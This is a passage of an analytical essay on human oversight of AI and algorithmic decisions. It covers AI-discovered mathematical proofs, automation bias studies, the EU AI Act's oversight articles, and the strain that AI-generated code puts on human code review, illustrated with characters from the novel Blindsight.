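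A good test of whether these people understood the proof is whether they could do something new with it. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, used the AI algorithms to prove a more general theorem, that an ordinary machine can imitate a nondeterministic Turing machine faster than had seemed possible. A nondeterministic Turing machine is an idealised computer that can follow many possible guesses at once.

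Hundreds of results had the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". One of them implied that trying every group is close to the best way to find a clique of friends. That may still be true, but ETH no longer supports it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose basing such results on an older and weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no method for 3-SAT runs in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero (2^(n^0.99), for example). The AI's savings grow more slowly than any such power of n, so they don't refute this assumption, and researchers can keep many of their arguments in a weaker form.

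Siri can't do any of this for the specialists on *Theseus*. When the crew's theory about the scramblers changes, he can report the change and who is upset about it, but he can't say which earlier conclusions depended on the old theory and which still hold.

Siri might object that these researchers had an easier job. O'Donnell and the others were already experts, and the AI's proof, however unreadable, contained ideas that people could grasp in days. Siri works with minds whose ideas humans may never be able to understand. The objection is fair, and the refutation doesn't show that people will be able to understand every future proof. But it does show that "nobody could have found this" and "nobody can understand this" are different claims, which Siri's account of his profession treats as the same.

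### The Fields medallists' statement

A person can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), another Computational Complexity post, Fortnow recalls starting graduate school in 1985, when his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked the whole proof. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

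On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a public argument based on this difference. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, while mathematicians solve problems as a means to understanding. They warn that producing true statements faster and faster could damage the conditions in which new ideas develop. Howlett noted in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

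The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections would not hold up over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. People took decades to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces.

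Nguyen's village sounds a little like Siri's defence of the Chinese Room, in which the whole system understands although no part of it does. But each villager understands some part and can explain it to a neighbour, who can ask questions and find mistakes, whereas Siri can't explain even his own part.

The medallists were writing about the purpose of mathematics, and an overseer may not share that purpose. Someone who needs a bridge to stay up can be content with a correct calculation. But overseers also have a practical need for understanding, because circumstances change. After ETH was disproved, people who had learned why the algorithm worked, and why it saved so little, could work out which older results to keep, which the Lean certificate did not show.

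In 2022 Fortnow wrote that he dreamed of an AI system that would fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. Mathematicians have ended up doing much of the explaining, and the checking is so reliable that they need not fear explaining something false.

### Why most decisions have no such check

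Very few of the answers that overseers have to judge are theorems. Take Sarasti's decision to send the crew into Rorschach. To check it in Lean, somebody would have to write down all the available actions, the probability of each outcome and how good or bad each one is. Suppose there are only two choices. The crew can stay out, or they can go in, which will certainly cost one life but has a probability p of yielding a warning that saves 1,000 people. On average, going in saves more lives than it costs if

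1,000 × p > 1

so if p is greater than one in a thousand. When p is one in a hundred, Lean will certify that going in saves more lives. When p is one in ten thousand, it will certify the reverse. Both proofs are perfect, and the crew still have to get p from Sarasti. The inequality also takes for granted that lives simply add up, and that it makes no difference whether the person who dies agreed to go.

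Engineers have met the same limit in software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. The proof rules out many common faults, but it holds only if the hardware works correctly. It also can't establish whether the specification is the right one, or whether a system that runs on seL4, such as a weapon, should have been built.

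A track record is the usual substitute for proof, but it is little help with decisions that people make only once. If a central bank raises interest rates and prices stop rising, nobody can rerun the year with lower rates to see whether the increase was the cause. For some decisions, including the one to approach Rorschach, the result may arrive too late to be useful.

Most decisions nevertheless rest partly on claims that people can check. A surgeon's advice to operate may depend on a scan, a biopsy, the hospital's record with that operation, and a judgment about how much pain a few more years of life are worth. A second laboratory can repeat the biopsy and anyone can ask for the record, but the judgment about pain is the patient's to make. The patient will be better off if the surgeon explains each of these separately instead of reporting only the conclusion.

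Mission Control could have asked for reports in that form, with the claims it could test listed separately from those it had to take on trust. Siri would have needed help sorting them, because recognising what would count as a test takes some knowledge of the subject. His 82 percent estimate that James had become too trusting would have gone on the second list, along with nearly everything else he knew about the crew.

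## Human approval that exists mainly on paper

When nobody can check a machine's answer outright, institutions often require a person to approve it before anyone acts on it. Judges consider a computer's risk score before sentencing, and programmers approve AI-written code. Major Bates's inspections of her new robots are this kind of approval, and Siri suspects they are only a ritual.

An approval helps only if the reviewer would sometimes withhold it, and would do so more often when the machine is wrong. The paperwork can't show this, because a signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer was careful. Sarasti's orders would likewise have looked the same if he was only the Captain's figurehead.

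### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a computer recommends stopping somebody's disability payments and an official must approve it. She needs information about the case, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to refuse, and some confidence that refusing won't hurt her. If she lacks any one of these, she will tend to approve whatever arrives or refuse more or less at random.

If her screen shows only a name and a score, she has nothing to compare the score with. The Patriot operators who shot down a British Tornado were in roughly the same position. If she has the whole file but can't interpret a medical report, the extra pages don't help her. If she can attach a comment but the payments stop anyway, she has no authority, however well she understands the case.

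Human oversight can fail for lack of time even when the other conditions hold. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had a brake and full authority to use it, but 0.2 seconds was too little time to react.

The effort of refusing is easier to overlook. Suppose the official can approve with one click, but to refuse she has to write a page of reasons and get a supervisor to sign it. She keeps her authority, but on a busy afternoon she will probably use it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The official may also have a manager who counts how many cases she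 closes.

Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions can make decisions worse. Let e be the share of the computer's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that she overturns, and f the share of right ones that she overturns by mistake. For yes-or-no decisions, her review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the computer is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and the official overturns 40 percent of its wrong recommendations and 5 percent of its right ones. She corrects 40 errors but adds 45. With a worse computer, wrong in 300 cases, she would correct 120 errors and add only 35. If the computer is wrong once in a hundred cases, she has to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one for her changes to reduce the total number of errors. This is a numerical version of Szpindel's joke about second-guessing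 vampires.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If wrongly stopping a payment does far more harm than wrongly continuing one, an official who increases the total number of errors may still be worth having.

### Automation bias

People tend to rely on a machine's advice more than they should. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when somebody misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when somebody follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

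Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission in an experiment published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

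| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, treats this as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could hardly have told its experts from its beginners.

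The experiment has limits. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the results don't show how they would have done alone. No patient's treatment depended on their answers, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 12 times in 40.

Reviewers can also fail even when they often disagree with the machine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals largely ignored the advice, according to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), but this offered little protection because they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Changing the AI worked better. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, though it didn't eliminate it, according to a later account by the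 EU Policy Lab (2025).

### Rules that protect the system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having somebody sign each decision. Fourteen relied on human discretion. The other seven required "meaningful" human involvement but didn't define it precisely.

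Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining how an algorithm works may not help, since in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

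Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it persuades governments and the public to accept systems they would otherwise reject. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about the tool and required a written warning with the scores, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with any errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence. The court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence also doesn't cover cases where a score does change the outcome.

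He concludes that an agency that wouldn't trust an algorithm without a reviewer should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to publish its reasons, including evidence that the proposed human review works, and to get public approval. People would then exercise most of their control when deciding whether to adopt the system.

A weak reviewer can still be useful to an institution that wants somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in its summary of the idea that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

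One of Madeleine Clare Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it was shut and reduced the emergency cooling, and many accounts then blamed operator error. The operators did make a serious mistake, but the panel had misled them about the valve's position, which was what they most needed to know.

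Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief also said that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department's leaders had chosen the system, but the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

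Herzberg's death fits Elish's account less neatly. Prosecutors decided that Uber, which was testing the car, was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, although her job was to watch the road whether or not the car alerted her. She deserved some of the blame. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It should have expected lapses from one person who had to stay alert for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself.

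### When reviewers catch the error

The best reply to Green comes from a study he cites himself. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They use a tool that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so some families received wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

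Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found another benefit in the same county. If the tool had decided alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went to investigation would have been 20 percent. Staff who used the tool but made their own decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent. The effect on accuracy was more mixed, so the study doesn't show that human review improved the decisions in every respect.

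Allegheny's tool calculated its score from government records, while the staff also knew what the caller had alleged. The radiologists had no such advantage, because they were looking at the same picture as the supposed AI. A reviewer with separate information can notice that something is wrong without being better than the machine at its own task.

Some laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the others paid online workers, who had good reason to finish quickly, to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. But Dratsch's radiologists show that expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias.

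Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors weren't copying its assessments, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

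Green could accept the Allegheny findings without giving up his proposal. Most of the policies he surveyed assume that review works, and he wants agencies to show that it does before they rely on it. Researchers found evidence in Allegheny that it did.

### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a human signature for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, asylum and criminal justice. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

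The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This might have prevented the arrest in Detroit, but the law allows exemptions for police and border authorities where the requirement is disproportionate under European or national law.

*Article 26* of the Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two provisions cover information, competence and the authority to refuse. Neither mentions giving these people enough time or protecting them from a penalty for refusing, although a court could perhaps treat both as part of "support".

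Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a related weakness in Article 14. It makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from conditions the deployer controls, such as workload. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think this shouldn't be enough, because the law requires effective oversight. But a violation would be hard to prove, since one bad approval doesn't establish bias and people may disagree about the right decision.

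They discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. That breaks the provider's rule, but the employer may still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. An investigator would then struggle to prove that automation bias had stopped the overseer from objecting.

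Providers and deployers don't have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws the Act lists. Lawmakers fast-tracked the amendment to beat the original deadline, and it came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

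A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. This group includes many of the government algorithms that worried Green.

### Reviewing twice as much code

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the usual models of oversight assume that a system produces an output and a person receives it. AI that writes software makes this kind of oversight harder, because it can produce changes faster than people can read them.

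He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was accepted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review first. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase, and the study's main estimate of the gain associated with AI is about 1.5 times.

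A simple calculation shows what doubling does to review. Suppose ten reviewers each have ten hours a month for 200 changes:

10 × 600 minutes ÷ 200 changes = 30 minutes per change

If output doubles to 400 changes and the reviewers work the same hours, they have 15 minutes for each change. The changes at this company also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. If every change were of median length, the reviewers' time would fall from about 51 seconds a line to 15.

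The company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while its number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 percent to 21. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 percent to 84. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 earlier pull requests.

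| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but these were a much smaller share of the total. About nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

The share of changes that developers later undid, or reverted, stayed roughly constant and even declined slightly. AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes in the next two weeks either. If human review had been the main thing keeping bad code out, more of it should have got through, and developers would have had to revert more changes. These results are evidence against the simple story that review collapsed and quality collapsed with it.

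Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, the AI's code may have needed less correction, or human comments may never have prevented many reverts. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. He and colleagues also consider reverts a weak measure of quality because they can miss security holes, failures that appear months later, and code that becomes hard to maintain. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage. Reviewing code also teaches people how it works, and the number of reverts wouldn't show if reviewers were learning less.

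The company's target may also have discouraged refusals. It counted accepted changes, so blocking one lowered the total even if the reviewer had found a fault. The study doesn't report that anyone suffered for refusing, but a company that wants careful review shouldn't measure success only by how many changes reviewers accept.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. In the example with ten reviewers, letting software approve 200 minor changes would restore the reviewers' 30 minutes for each of the other 200. People would formally approve fewer changes but might properly review more of them, provided somebody could identify the minor changes reliably.

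The company would still need to find out whether reviewers who approved changes without comment had read every line and found nothing wrong or had clicked without looking. Airport software tests screeners by sometimes inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and recording whether the screener notices. A software company could similarly plant faulty changes among the real ones and block them from reaching the product. The share of planted changes that reviewers rejected would give an estimate of c, and the share of sound changes that they wrongly rejected would give f.
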